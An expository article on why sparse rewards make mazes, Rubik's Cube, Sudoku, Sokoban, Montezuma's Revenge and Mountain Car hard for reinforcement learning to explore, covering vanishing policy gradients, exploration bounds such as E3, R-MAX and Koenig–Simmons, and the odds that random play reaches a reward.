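# Sparse rewards in games: why mazes, Rubik's Cube and Sudoku are hard for reinforcement learning to explore

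## Sparse rewards and the six games

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher numbers later. This works well when the rewards separate good moves from bad ones along the way. In some games they don't, and researchers call such rewards sparse. For example, a program earns nothing for a Rubik's Cube one turn from solved, the same as for a thoroughly scrambled one, so until it first solves the cube it has no success to learn from.

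Six games recur in writing on sparse rewards: mazes, Rubik's Cube, Sudoku, Sokoban, Montezuma's Revenge and Mountain Car. Noever and Burdick (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 on solved puzzles. *Puzzle Solving without Search or Human Knowledge*, their paper on the work, groups all six games and says that mazes, the cube and Sudoku demand exploration across a "flat fitness or optimization landscape". This is a fair first description, but it does not distinguish between the game itself, the reward a programmer attached to it, the position where play begins and what the learning program knows beforehand. The six games differ in all four respects.

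### The parts of a learning problem

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is the game it plays. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the arrangement of stickers on a cube. The agent picks an action, such as a quarter turn of the front face, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt at the game, from the starting position to success, failure or a step limit, and the horizon is its length in steps.

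A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, describes it as a mapping from perceived states to actions. It can be a lookup table, but in current work it is more often a neural network. The random policy picks every available action with equal probability, and most programs start with a policy close to it.

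The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards over the episode. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours shorter solutions even when all solutions earn the same reward.

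Most methods also keep a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from each state. The environment hands out rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and as Sutton and Barto put it, "Without rewards there could be no values". A common way to update the estimate after a move from state s to state s′ is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a small step size. The bracket measures how far the old estimate for s was off, given the reward r and the estimate for the state that followed. Now suppose that the table of values starts at zero and that the move earned zero. The bracket comes to 0 + 0 − 0 and the table stays as it was. A million such moves leave it untouched. Only when the program stumbles on the goal does the state just before it acquire a positive value; on a later visit the state before that one does, and in this way the information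 creeps back towards the start. Methods that skip the value table and adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the average return, have the same trouble. If every episode returns zero, the estimated direction is zero as well.

So the agent must explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. This is adequate when a few random deviations are enough to find something useful. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) point out in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent gets stuck when they are not enough. All its estimates are equal, so epsilon-greedy chooses evenly among the actions, which is the same policy that failed to find a reward.

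### Sparse, dense and deceptive rewards

A sparse reward is zero, or the same constant, at almost every step and changes only on rare events such as solving the puzzle. Catacora Ocana and colleagues instead say an environment has sparse rewards if a random policy has almost no chance of reaching one, either because the reward is far from the start or because it exists for only a few moments. Under their definition, sparsity depends partly on where play begins. If a Rubik's Cube starts one quarter turn from solved, a random quarter turn solves it one time in twelve, so the reward is easy to find.

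A bicycle lock with four dials illustrates a flat landscape. Of its 10,000 codes, 9,999 leave the lock shut, including those with three digits right, so a failed attempt gives no clue about what to try next. If each dial clicked on reaching its correct digit, opening the lock would take at most forty trials. The landscape metaphor comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 imagined genotypes as places on a map and reproductive success as height. In reinforcement learning, the places are policies and the height is the expected return. The landscape of a game like the cube does slope very slightly, because even the random policy has a minute chance of success and small changes to the policy alter that chance, but a program that estimates heights from a long run of failures cannot measure the slope.

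A dense reward changes often enough to tell better moves from worse ones along the way. More frequent rewards don't always help, however, as *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) shows with a grid world where the agent must walk from a start square to a goal square. The paper compares three reward rules. Under the sparse rule, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The helpful rule adds small rewards at regular intervals along the shortest path, each given on the first visit, and epsilon-greedy does well. Under the distracting rule, the small rewards lead away from the goal, and the paper finds that the quantity governing how fast epsilon-greedy learns can be exponentially small, much as it is under the sparse rule.

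Rewards that favour the right actions can still differ in how well an agent learns from them. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) used a linear program to assign every state its own reward, then compared the result with another fully dense reward, under which the best action was worth only slightly more than the alternatives. A standard learning method did much worse with the second reward. The optimised reward was also negative at every intermediate state, so that the agent would not come to prefer those states to the goal.

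A deceptive reward increases along paths that lead away from the solution. *Go-Explore* (2019) ranks deceptive rewards as harder than sparse ones because an agent that follows them can get stuck on a poor solution. The sequel, *First return, then explore* (2020), gives the example of a robot rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to a machine, which may lead it into a dead end near the machine. *Reward Inflation* (2026) creates the same trap on a slippery eight-by-eight grid. One goal gives a reward of 0.25 and is at least five moves from the start, while another gives 1.0 and is in the far corner, at least fourteen moves away. A run counts as trapped if the final policy reaches the 0.25 goal more often than the 1.0 goal over 1,000 test episodes.

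Rewards can also be frequent but unhelpful without being deceptive. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) formally defines a reward as "potentially sparse", however regularly it arrives, if adding some scheme of intermediate rewards (reward shaping) would improve the score of the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward. If no such scheme helps, that policy was already optimal. Mountain Car is a good example of a frequent but unhelpful reward, because it gives the same reward at every step.

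### The rules and rewards of the six games

Researchers rarely write these games from scratch. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is a library of 22 simulated environments that includes mazes, Rubik's Cube, Sudoku and Sokoban. The other two games come with software from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source tools for reinforcement learning. The descriptions below are of these versions unless otherwise stated.

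In the maze, the agent starts on one cell of a grid and must reach a single target cell. It can move up, right, down or left, except where walls block the way. The program generates a new maze for each episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else. In this version, its input contains the whole maze, its own position and the target's position, but it must learn from scratch how those numbers relate to reward.

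Rubik's Cube has six faces that turn, and it is solved when every face shows one colour. Only one of its about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations is solved. (Noever and Burdick give 4.9 × 10¹⁹, but the paper they cite for the cube gives 4.3 × 10¹⁹.) That paper, *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018), allows 12 actions, a quarter turn of each face in either direction. With these actions, no cube is more than 26 moves from solved. The Jumanji version, documented in InstaDeep's *RubiksCube*, also counts half turns as single moves, which makes 18 actions and a maximum distance of 20. It stops an episode after 200 steps.

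The two versions also use different rewards. McAleer and colleagues give +1 for reaching the solved state and −1 for every other step, while Jumanji gives 1 for solving and 0 otherwise. The penalty per step makes a short solution score better than a long one. Jumanji's scheme does this only if the learner discounts later rewards. The choice matters less for a program that has not yet solved anything. Two hundred failed moves total −200 under the first scheme and 0 under Jumanji's, but under either one, all failures of that length score the same.

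In Sudoku, the player completes a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, each column and each 3 × 3 block contains every digit from 1 to 9. Each action consists of a row, a column and a digit. According to InstaDeep's *Sudoku*, the software marks an action as legal if the cell is empty and the digit does not clash with those already there, and it gives a reward of 1 at the end if the board is valid and 0 otherwise. A person solving Sudoku with a pencil can erase a digit, but the agent cannot, because the software only lets it fill empty cells.

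An agent working on a Sudoku puzzle searches the partly filled boards it can reach from the given clues. The figure often quoted as the size of Sudoku, 6.67 × 10²¹, instead counts all completed valid grids, only one of which solves a properly made puzzle. One puzzle that Noever and Burdick print has 35 clues and 46 blanks. Filling in any subset of the blanks correctly gives 2⁴⁶, or about 7 × 10¹³, different boards, and boards with mistakes add to that. A loose upper bound is 10⁴⁶, since each blank is either empty or holds one of nine digits. A puzzle with five blanks has at most 100,000 boards.

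Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. InstaDeep's *Sokoban Environment* uses a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and draws its levels from a set of 900,000. The player can move up, down, left or right. Trying to push two boxes at once does nothing but still uses one of the 120 steps.

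The reward is less sparse than in the other puzzles: +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for completing the level, and −0.1 per step. An agent that starts with all four boxes off target and solves the level in 50 moves therefore earns 4 + 10 − 5 = 9. One that never touches a box earns −12 over 120 steps. One that pushes three boxes onto targets but jams the fourth in a corner earns −9 over the same number of steps, which is better than doing nothing but leaves the level unsolvable. The box rewards therefore guide the learner, but sometimes into a dead end.

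Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari 2600 video game in which an explorer looks for treasure in a fortress full of deadly creatures. Farama Foundation's *MontezumaRevenge* lists 18 actions, which are combinations of joystick direction and fire button. The agent usually receives the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, and its rewards come from the game's score. In the opening room, the explorer has to fetch a key, carry it back the way he came and unlock one of two doors, and he can lose one of his six lives with a wrong step. The official goal is to find the treasure, but researchers normally judge a program by its points.

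Mountain Car puts an underpowered car at the bottom of a valley and asks it to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* traces the problem to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990. The agent can accelerate left (a = 0), coast (a = 1) or accelerate right (a = 2), and with x for the position the car's velocity changes at each step by

0.001(a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

The engine changes the car's velocity by at most 0.001 per step, and the slope by up to 0.0025. At x = 0, on the way up to the flag at x = 0.5, a car at full throttle still loses 0.0015 of its velocity per step. It has to back up the left-hand hill first and gain speed on the way down. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends after 200 steps, so an attempt that nearly reached the flag and one that stayed in the valley both score −200. If the value table starts at zero, the penalty lowers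 the values of states the agent has visited while unvisited ones stay at zero, so a greedy agent tends to choose moves it has tried less. This weakly encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states, but gives it no information about where the flag is.

| Game | Positions | Solutions | Can moves be undone? | Does the learner know the rules? | Can play start anywhere? | How informative is the usual reward? |
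|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | At most one per cell: 100 on a 10 × 10 grid | One target cell | Yes | Legal moves only | Yes | Silent until the target |
| Rubik's Cube | About 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | One | Yes | Not by default; easy to supply exactly | Yes; the number of scrambling turns is adjustable | Silent until solved |
| Sudoku | Depends on the blanks; over 7 × 10¹³ with 46 | One completed grid | Not in Jumanji; yes on paper | Legal digits only | Yes, from any partly filled board | Silent until the end |
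| Sokoban | Under 3.8 × 10⁸ per level | One arrangement of boxes | Often not | Not by default; easy to supply exactly | Yes, in software | Partly informative, sometimes misleading |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No published count found; very large | No single one in practice; score counts | Only in part | No; screen images only | Normally the first room; an emulator can restore saved moments | Rare points |
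| Mountain Car | A continuum of positions and velocities | Any position at or past the flag | Roughly; the car can roll back | Usually not, though two short equations state them | Starting range is adjustable, always at rest | −1 at every step, whatever the agent does |

The Sokoban figure is an upper bound, since it includes every way to place four identical boxes and one player on 100 squares, and walls rule some of these out. Even so, it is about 10¹¹ times smaller than the figure for the cube, and the maze has fewer positions still. The number of positions is evidently a poor guide to how hard a game is to learn, because it leaves out how far the reward is from the start, how many mistakes can't be undone, and what the agent could have known before its first move.

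### Exploration, search and computational complexity

A game can be hard to explore or hard to search, and the two difficulties have little to do with each other. An agent explores when it does not know what its actions lead to or where the reward is, and has to find out by acting. A program that has the rules can search instead, calculating the consequences of moves without making them and looking ahead through as many positions as time allows. Murphy makes the same distinction. If the rules and rewards are known and the states fit in a table, dynamic programming finds the best policy without exploration, by working out the value of each state from the values of its successors.

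Computational complexity, unlike either of these, describes how the work of solving a family of problems grows as the problems get larger, even for a program with complete information about them. Bonnet and colleagues say that many of the tasks in Jumanji are NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The term applies only to families of problems of increasing size. The ordinary 3 × 3 × 3 cube is a single puzzle with a fixed number of positions, so calling it NP-hard is a mistake.

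Rubik's Cube shows that exploration and search are separate difficulties. McAleer and colleagues scrambled 640 cubes with 1,000 random turns each and gave them to a program by Herbert Kociemba, which uses the mathematics of the cube to bring each one into a smaller set of positions and solves it from there. It solved every cube in under a second. Another hand-written program, by Richard Korf, always finds the shortest solution, and it needed more than six days for a single cube. Both programs have the rules built in, so the extra time goes into searching for the shortest solution instead of any solution. An ordinary reinforcement learning program has trouble with exploration. McAleer and colleagues warn that if it starts from random scrambles, it might never solve the cube and so never receive a learning signal, which is why their own solver trains on positions generated from the solved state.

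Finding the shortest route through a maze is easy by the standards of complexity theory if the program has a map. It can search outwards from the start and visit each cell at most once. Without the map, and with a reward only at the goal, the number of attempts that epsilon-greedy needs can grow exponentially with the length of the route.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard mainly because the agent lacks knowledge. The Farama Foundation notes that Atari games are entirely deterministic unless someone adds randomness, so a memorised list of button presses would be enough to solve the original game, and the whole difficulty is finding that list. In Mountain Car, the missing knowledge is a one-line policy that anyone who has read the equations can write. The policy always accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving, so the car climbs a little higher on each swing until it reaches the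 flag.

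## What mathematics proves about learning on a flat reward landscape

Many reinforcement learning programs improve their policy by gradient ascent. The policy contains adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and its gradient is a list of slopes, one per number, showing how much the expected return would rise if that number increased slightly. The program estimates the slopes, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that raises the expected return, and repeats. On a flat landscape the slopes are close to zero, and for simple games theorists can calculate exactly how close. They have also proved which programs avoid this problem, and in one case subtracting 1 from the reward for every move is enough.

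### The policy gradient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient in its standard form:

∇V(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[∇ log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)]

V(s₀) is the expected return from the starting state s₀, and ∇ is the slope with respect to each of the policy's adjustable numbers. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, so ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move those numbers to make that action more likely. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. E is an average over the states the policy visits and the actions it picks there, with earlier visits counting for more. The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns this per-step average into a total for the whole episode.

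The update therefore favours actions in proportion to the return that follows them. If the policy never takes an action that leads to a reward, every Q in the average is zero, so the gradient is zero too, however bad the policy is. In practice a program can rarely compute Q or the average exactly, so it plays a batch of episodes and uses the returns from those episodes instead.

### A lock with 20 choices

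A simple example is a lock that opens for only one sequence of 20 binary choices. The program earns a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise, without discounting. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so a uniformly random policy opens the lock once in 1,048,576 episodes on average.

Suppose the policy has one number θ for each choice and picks the right option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is ½ when θ = 0. The slope of log p is 1 − p, or ½ at the start. Failed episodes return 0, so only successes contribute to the average, and the exact slope of the expected return for each choice is ½ × 1/1,048,576, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

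This slope is tiny, but it points the right way for all 20 choices. A program that could calculate the slope exactly and moved each θ by that amount would need about 237,000 updates to open the lock in half its attempts. It would need far fewer if it multiplied the slope by a large factor.

A program that has to estimate the slope from play has a worse problem. In a batch of 10,000 episodes, the chance of even one success is about 1%. In the other 99% of batches, the estimate is exactly zero for every choice, so multiplying it by a large factor doesn't help. In a batch with one success, the estimate is ½ ÷ 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a hundred times too high. The estimates are correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance the many zeros. If the program moves each θ by the estimate from a successful batch, its chance of opening the lock next time goes up by a factor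 of only 1.0005.

A constant penalty for every choice does not change the exact gradient when episodes have a fixed length. If the penalty is 1 and each episode has 20 steps, a failure returns −20 and a success −19. The penalty adds −20 times the average of ∇ log π to the gradient, and this average is zero. With p at ½, the slope of the log-probability is +½ for the right option and −½ for the wrong one, and the program chooses each equally often. The same cancellation occurs for any policy because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so any increase in one is offset by decreases in the others.

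It can even make the estimate worse. Each episode now contributes +10 or −10 to the slope for each choice, and averaged over a batch of 10,000 episodes, these contributions leave a random error of about 0.1, some 200,000 times the true slope. Programs usually remove this error by first subtracting the batch's average return from each episode's return, so a batch without a success again gives an estimate of exactly zero.

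### Vanishing gradients on a long chain

Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this for a chain of H + 2 states. The program starts at one end and can earn a reward only at the other. It has four actions in each state, one of which leads on towards the reward, and the discount factor is H/(H + 1), so rewards about H steps away still count. Agarwal and colleagues consider any policy that gives every action some probability but gives the right one less than ¼ in every state. Their Proposition 4.1 puts the size of the gradient at no more than

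(1/3)^(H/4)

while the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at least about (H + 1)/8. A policy can be close to worthless and still have almost no slope.

The bound also applies to higher derivatives, up to an order of roughly H/(40 log 2H). Some optimisation methods use the second derivative, which measures how the slope changes, to escape flat points that are not the maximum. On this chain, the second derivative and several beyond it are close to zero, so these methods would have almost no curvature to use.

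The proposition covers the first derivative only when H/(40 log 2H) − 1 is at least 1, which requires a chain length H of 562 or more. At H = 562, the bound is about 10⁻⁶⁷ and the shortfall in return is at least 70. The proposition gives no bound on the slope for a lock with 20 choices, so the slope in a small game has to be computed directly, as above.

These gradients are exact, with no sampling error, but Agarwal and colleagues expect numerical trouble even for a program that could calculate them. If the lock had 40 choices instead of 20, for example, the slope would be about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding a change of that size to a weight near 1 has no effect.

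Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove a broader but less precise result. They show that a policy's gradient tends to zero as rewards become sparser, assuming that the policy keeps some randomness and that the slopes of its log-probabilities stay within a fixed limit. They propose replacing the true gradient with a substitute. To compute it, they train several exploratory copies of the policy on substitute rewards, measure how the real reward responds to changes in the copies, and trace those slopes back to the original policy. The substitute gradient is biased, which they accept because the true one provides so little signal. Similar proofs of an exponentially flat region now exist for language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

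Two further theorems by Agarwal and colleagues help to separate the causes of the trouble. One concerns the starting position. For a simple form of gradient ascent with exact gradients, they bound the number of updates needed to get within ε of the best return by

64γSA D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time the best policy spends there and the chance of starting there. If every episode starts at the far end of the chain, some states on the route have no chance of being the start, D is infinite and the bound is empty. If episodes start in all S states equally often, D is at most S and the guarantee holds. The game and the reward are the same in both cases. This is a mathematical reason for starting some episodes close to the goal, as McAleer and colleagues did when they trained their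 cube solver on positions generated from the solved state.

The other theorem is about the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update so that rarely visited states count as much as common ones. With exact calculations, it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. Suppose the policy's input in the lock includes whether all choices so far have been right. The ordinary slope for the last choice is then the product of three numbers: a 1 in 524,288 chance of arriving there without a mistake, a ½ chance of picking the right option, and an advantage of ½, meaning how much better that option is than the policy's average. The natural gradient keeps only the advantage, so its update there is about a million times larger. The rescaling fixes the flatness, but calculating the advantage still requires information about what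 happens in a situation the program reaches once in 524,288 episodes.

### Worst cases for every method

Agarwal and colleagues limit Proposition 4.1 to methods that look for a policy with a small gradient. Such methods would stop at their starting point, where the gradient is already small. Other algorithms solve the same chain in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of its length.

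However, no learning method can explore every game efficiently. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) considers games without chance events in which the program has A actions and each episode lasts T steps. Its Theorem 2.1 shows that about A^T/2 episodes are always enough for an even chance of finding the best policy, and that every learning method needs that many in some game. There are A^T possible sequences of actions. If only one earns a reward and nothing along the way distinguishes it, the program can do no better than try them one after another, and it must try about half of them for an even chance of finding the reward.

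For the lock, A^T/2 is 524,288 episodes. The random policy needs about 727,000 for an even chance because it repeats some sequences. The best conceivable method is only about 1.4 times faster, so little of the difficulty in this version of the lock comes from the learning method.

The lock can become far easier to open if a light turns on after the first wrong choice and stays on. The light brings no reward and the program isn't told what it means, so the reward landscape is exactly as flat as before. But the program now chooses in only 39 distinguishable situations: one at the first step, and two, light on or light off, at each of the other 19. Each situation has two options, so there are 78 combinations to try. A program that records where each option leads can direct every episode towards a combination it has not yet tried, and will open the lock within 78 episodes. With gradient ascent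 on the reward alone, the success rate is still about one episode in a million.

The algorithms with polynomial guarantees use this. The first was E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit". It keeps statistics on where actions lead and treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. It then uses the known states to plan, either to collect a nearly optimal return without leaving them or to reach an unknown state quickly. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that with high probability E3 comes within a chosen margin of the best return after a number of moves polynomial in the number of states, the horizon, the largest reward and the required precision. This holds even in games with chance events.

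R-MAX, a later algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, does not explicitly decide whether to explore or exploit. It treats any action it has not tried enough as leading to the highest possible reward, and plans accordingly. The plan either earns a high return or takes the program somewhere new. For games without chance events, Laidlaw and colleagues give its bound as S × A × T steps. For the lock with the light, that is 39 × 2 × 20 = 1,560 steps, or the same 78 episodes.

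The polynomial guarantee depends on S, the number of states. Jumanji's version of Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, 18 actions and 200 steps per episode, and the product is about 1.5 × 10²³. A program making a billion moves a second would take five million years to make that many. A polynomial guarantee is a great improvement on an exponential one when there are few states, but the number of states in a puzzle can itself grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. In the lock without the light, a program can only tell its situations apart by remembering every choice so far, which makes over a million different situations at the end alone.

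The guarantee is so weak for the cube because it treats every position as unrelated to the others, so the program can't use what it learns about one scramble on the next. A neural network may do much better by applying what it learned in one position to similar ones, but Kearns and Singh list very large state spaces among the cases their theorem does not cover. They also assume that the program can observe the state, which a single screen image from Montezuma's Revenge may not fully show.

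### Charging for every move

E3 and R-MAX both build a model of the game, but Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed that a much simpler program can also avoid exponential exploration. Steven Whitehead and others had earlier concluded that, without prior knowledge or additions to the method, reinforcement learning could need exponentially many moves to find a goal, even in games without chance events. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Koenig and Simmons proved that changing the reward or the starting values is enough to avoid this. They extended the analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

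The program is a plain form of Q-learning. It keeps a table with one value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, all zero at first, always takes the action with the highest value, and breaks ties arbitrarily. After moving from s to s′ it replaces the old entry by

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (the highest value in s′)

It has no map, makes no plans and never takes a deliberately random action.

Take a corridor of five cells with the goal in cell 5. Cell 1 has a single door, to cell 2. Cells 2, 3 and 4 each have two identical doors, one leading onward and the other back to cell 1. First let the program earn 1 for reaching cell 5 and 0 for everything else. Every update before then replaces 0 with 0. If the program breaks ties by a fixed rule that prefers the wrong door, it goes round in circles forever. If it breaks them by chance, it wanders at random. Writing x for the average number of moves from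 cell 1, the cells give

x = 2.75 + 0.875x

so x is 22. For n cells, Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, gives the average as 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2. Each extra cell roughly doubles it, and with 20 cells it is 786,430.

In the next case, each move instead gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives nothing. Rewards are not discounted, and the program breaks every tie by choosing the door that leads back.

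| Move | From cell | Door | To cell | New value of that door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | onward | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | back | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | onward | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | onward | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | back | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | onward | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | onward | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | onward | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 4 | back | 1 | −3 |
| 10 | 1 | onward | 2 | −2 |
| 11 | 2 | onward | 3 | −2 |
| 12 | 3 | onward | 4 | −1 |
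| 13 | 4 | onward | 5 | −1 |

The program takes each wrong door once. After move 2, the door back from cell 2 has a value of −2 and the untried door is still at 0, so the program takes the untried one. The penalty lowers the value of doors already used, which steers the program toward untried ones, but it contains no information about where the goal is.

At the end, the values in the table add up to −13, and the program made 13 moves. This is always so. The update rule implies that on every move

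best value in the new cell = best value in the old cell + 1 − drop in the table entry

The best value is 0 in the start cell before the first move and 0 at the goal, so summing the equation over the whole journey shows that the number of moves equals the total drop in the table. Each entry can drop only so far, because it never falls below minus the true number of moves to the goal through that door. In the five-cell corridor these limits add up to 25, so the program reaches the goal within 25 moves however it breaks ties. With 20 cells the limit is 550 moves, while the program that earns a reward only at the goal takes 786,430 on average.

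The same accounting gives a general bound. If a game has n states and no two actions in a state have the same effect, the table has at most n² entries, and none can drop by more than about n. The program must therefore reach the goal in at most order n³ moves.

Without prior knowledge, no method can guarantee better than order n³ either. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a family of state spaces in which every such method may need (n³ − n)/6 moves, because all untried actions look alike and wrong choices send the program back through states it has already visited. A map can still save many moves in other state spaces. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 moves, while a program that explores in the same order but uses a map to take shortcuts between untried actions needs at most 3,974.

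The exponential figure for the goal-only reward depends on the doors that lead back to the start. In a plain corridor, where a wrong move costs only one cell, a random walk takes (n − 1)² moves on average, or 361 for 20 cells. Most mazes are closer to the plain corridor, since the agent can retrace its steps. But a tight step limit makes the figure exponential again, because every time-out returns the agent to the start. If an episode in the plain 20-cell corridor allows only the 19 moves the direct route needs, random play succeeds on average once in 262,144 episodes.

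Koenig also gets this effect without penalizing each action. He keeps the goal-only reward, with discounting, and starts every table entry at 1 instead of 0. If γ is 0.9, the entry for an action that doesn't reach the goal drops from 1 to 0.9 on its first trial, while entries for untried actions stay at 1. He proves that this program makes the same moves as the one penalized for each action, provided both break ties the same way. So a program can explore efficiently under the sparsest possible reward, but it needs optimistic starting values. These are at least as high as the returns it could achieve, so experience can only lower them.

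artint.info's *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that optimistically high starting values can keep an action looking good for a long time without any evidence for it, since a state looks bad only after all of its actions do. In games with chance events, an unlucky run of results can also push a good action's value too low. Koenig points out that a program that always takes the action with the highest value may then never try the good action again and never correct the mistake. His proofs for Q-learning cover only games without chance events.

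### What this means for Mountain Car

Mountain Car's penalty of 1 per step doesn't help a policy gradient program whose attempts all fail, but it does help one whose value table starts at zero, for the same reason as in the corridor. All true values are negative, so zero is an optimistic initial estimate.

The effect of a reward of −1 per step depends on the table's starting values. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every entry starts at −100. The first update gives −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, so the entry doesn't change, and the program has no more guidance than one that starts at zero and earns zero. If the entries start at −200, the first update gives −199. The action just tried now looks better than the others, so the program tends to repeat it. With the same reward and the same equations for the car, the starting values decide whether the program explores, wanders or gets stuck. Reports of whether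 an algorithm solved Mountain Car should therefore include them.

Koenig and Simmons's theorem does not strictly cover Mountain Car, because the theorem requires a finite number of states and the car's position and velocity are continuous. A programmer can divide position and velocity into, say, 40 intervals each, which gives 1,600 cells and, with three actions, 4,800 table entries. But one push may not move the car out of its cell, and the same action in the same cell can lead to different places depending on where in the cell the car started. A neural network departs further from the theorem because it has no separate entry for each state. Lowering the value of a visited state may therefore also lower the values of unvisited states, which then lose the advantage that would have led the program to try them.

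### From worst cases to particular games

Laidlaw and colleagues remark that the exponential worst case for random exploration does not predict how well programs do in practice. They propose a different measure, the effective horizon, which depends on how far ahead a program must look before random play reveals the best action. One reason the worst case predicts poorly is that a lower bound holds even if only one game is that hard. With 18 actions and 200 steps, there are A^T, or about 10²⁵¹, possible sequences of turns. This number overstates the difficulty of Rubik's Cube because a great many of those sequences solve it. The program can waste turns and undo them along the way.

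Upper bounds can greatly overstate how many moves an ordinary game needs, because they have to hold for the hardest game of a given size. For one fixed maze of 100 cells, with up to four moves from each and a route of at most 99 steps, the accounting argument allows up to about 40,000 moves. A maze with a short route and few dead ends would take a small fraction of that. These theorems also don't take into account the features of a particular game, such as the rule that a Sudoku row cannot contain the same digit twice or the fact that the cube looks much the same from several sides.

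The flat landscape therefore provably hinders programs that follow the reward's gradient, and in the case of the lock without the light, it hinders every method. Which of the six games resemble that lock is an empirical question that depends on how many action sequences earn the reward, how far the usual starting position is from the reward, and how often random play reaches it.

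## How often random play reaches the reward

A program that starts with the random policy gets its first reward only when random play produces one. We can estimate how long that takes using arithmetic for the cube, Sudoku and mazes, and arithmetic plus some physics for Mountain Car. In Sokoban the odds depend on the level, and in Montezuma's Revenge we can only find them by playing the game.

### Odds for the six games

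A program that turns the faces of a Rubik's Cube at random visits every position equally often in the long run, so it returns to the solved position on average once every 4.3 × 10¹⁹ moves. At a billion moves a second, that is about once every 1,370 years. If the program instead plays 200-move episodes from randomly chosen positions, it solves the cube in at most one episode in 2 × 10¹⁷.

Random turns are far more likely to solve the cube when it starts near the solved state. From five quarter turns away, the chance of making a particular five-turn solution is 1/12⁵, or one in 248,832. Some scrambles have several such solutions, since two turns on opposite faces can be made in either order. Allowing more than five moves helps little, because from a typical position near the solved one, one turn leads back and eleven lead further away. If this were true everywhere, the chance of ever getting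 back from five turns away would be 1/11⁵, or one in 161,051.

A Sudoku with 30 clues has 51 blanks. If the program fills each with a random digit, its chance of solving the puzzle is 9⁻⁵¹, or one in 4.6 × 10⁴⁸. This is about 10³¹ times smaller than the chance of solving the cube in a 200-move episode. One reason is that the cube program passes through up to 200 positions, any of which could be the solved one, while a Sudoku program that can't erase gets only one guess at the full grid. Restricting the program to legal digits helps a lot near the end of a puzzle. With five blanks left, random digits succeed once in 59,049 attempts, but if only one digit is legal in each blank, the restricted program always succeeds. Earlier in a hard puzzle, most blanks have several legal digits, and a wrong choice can leave another blank with none.

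Random play does much better in mazes. In a maze with exactly one route between any two cells, a random walk from the start to the target and back takes an average of

2(n − 1)d

moves, where n is the number of cells and d the distance to the target. With 100 cells and a target 30 moves away, the round trip averages 5,940 moves, so the outward journey takes fewer. The cube program would make that many moves in six microseconds. The formula assumes that the program picks only open directions. If it also walks into walls and wastes a step each time, the average rises to 4nd, or 12,000. Since d is always less than n, both figures grow at most with the square of the number of cells.

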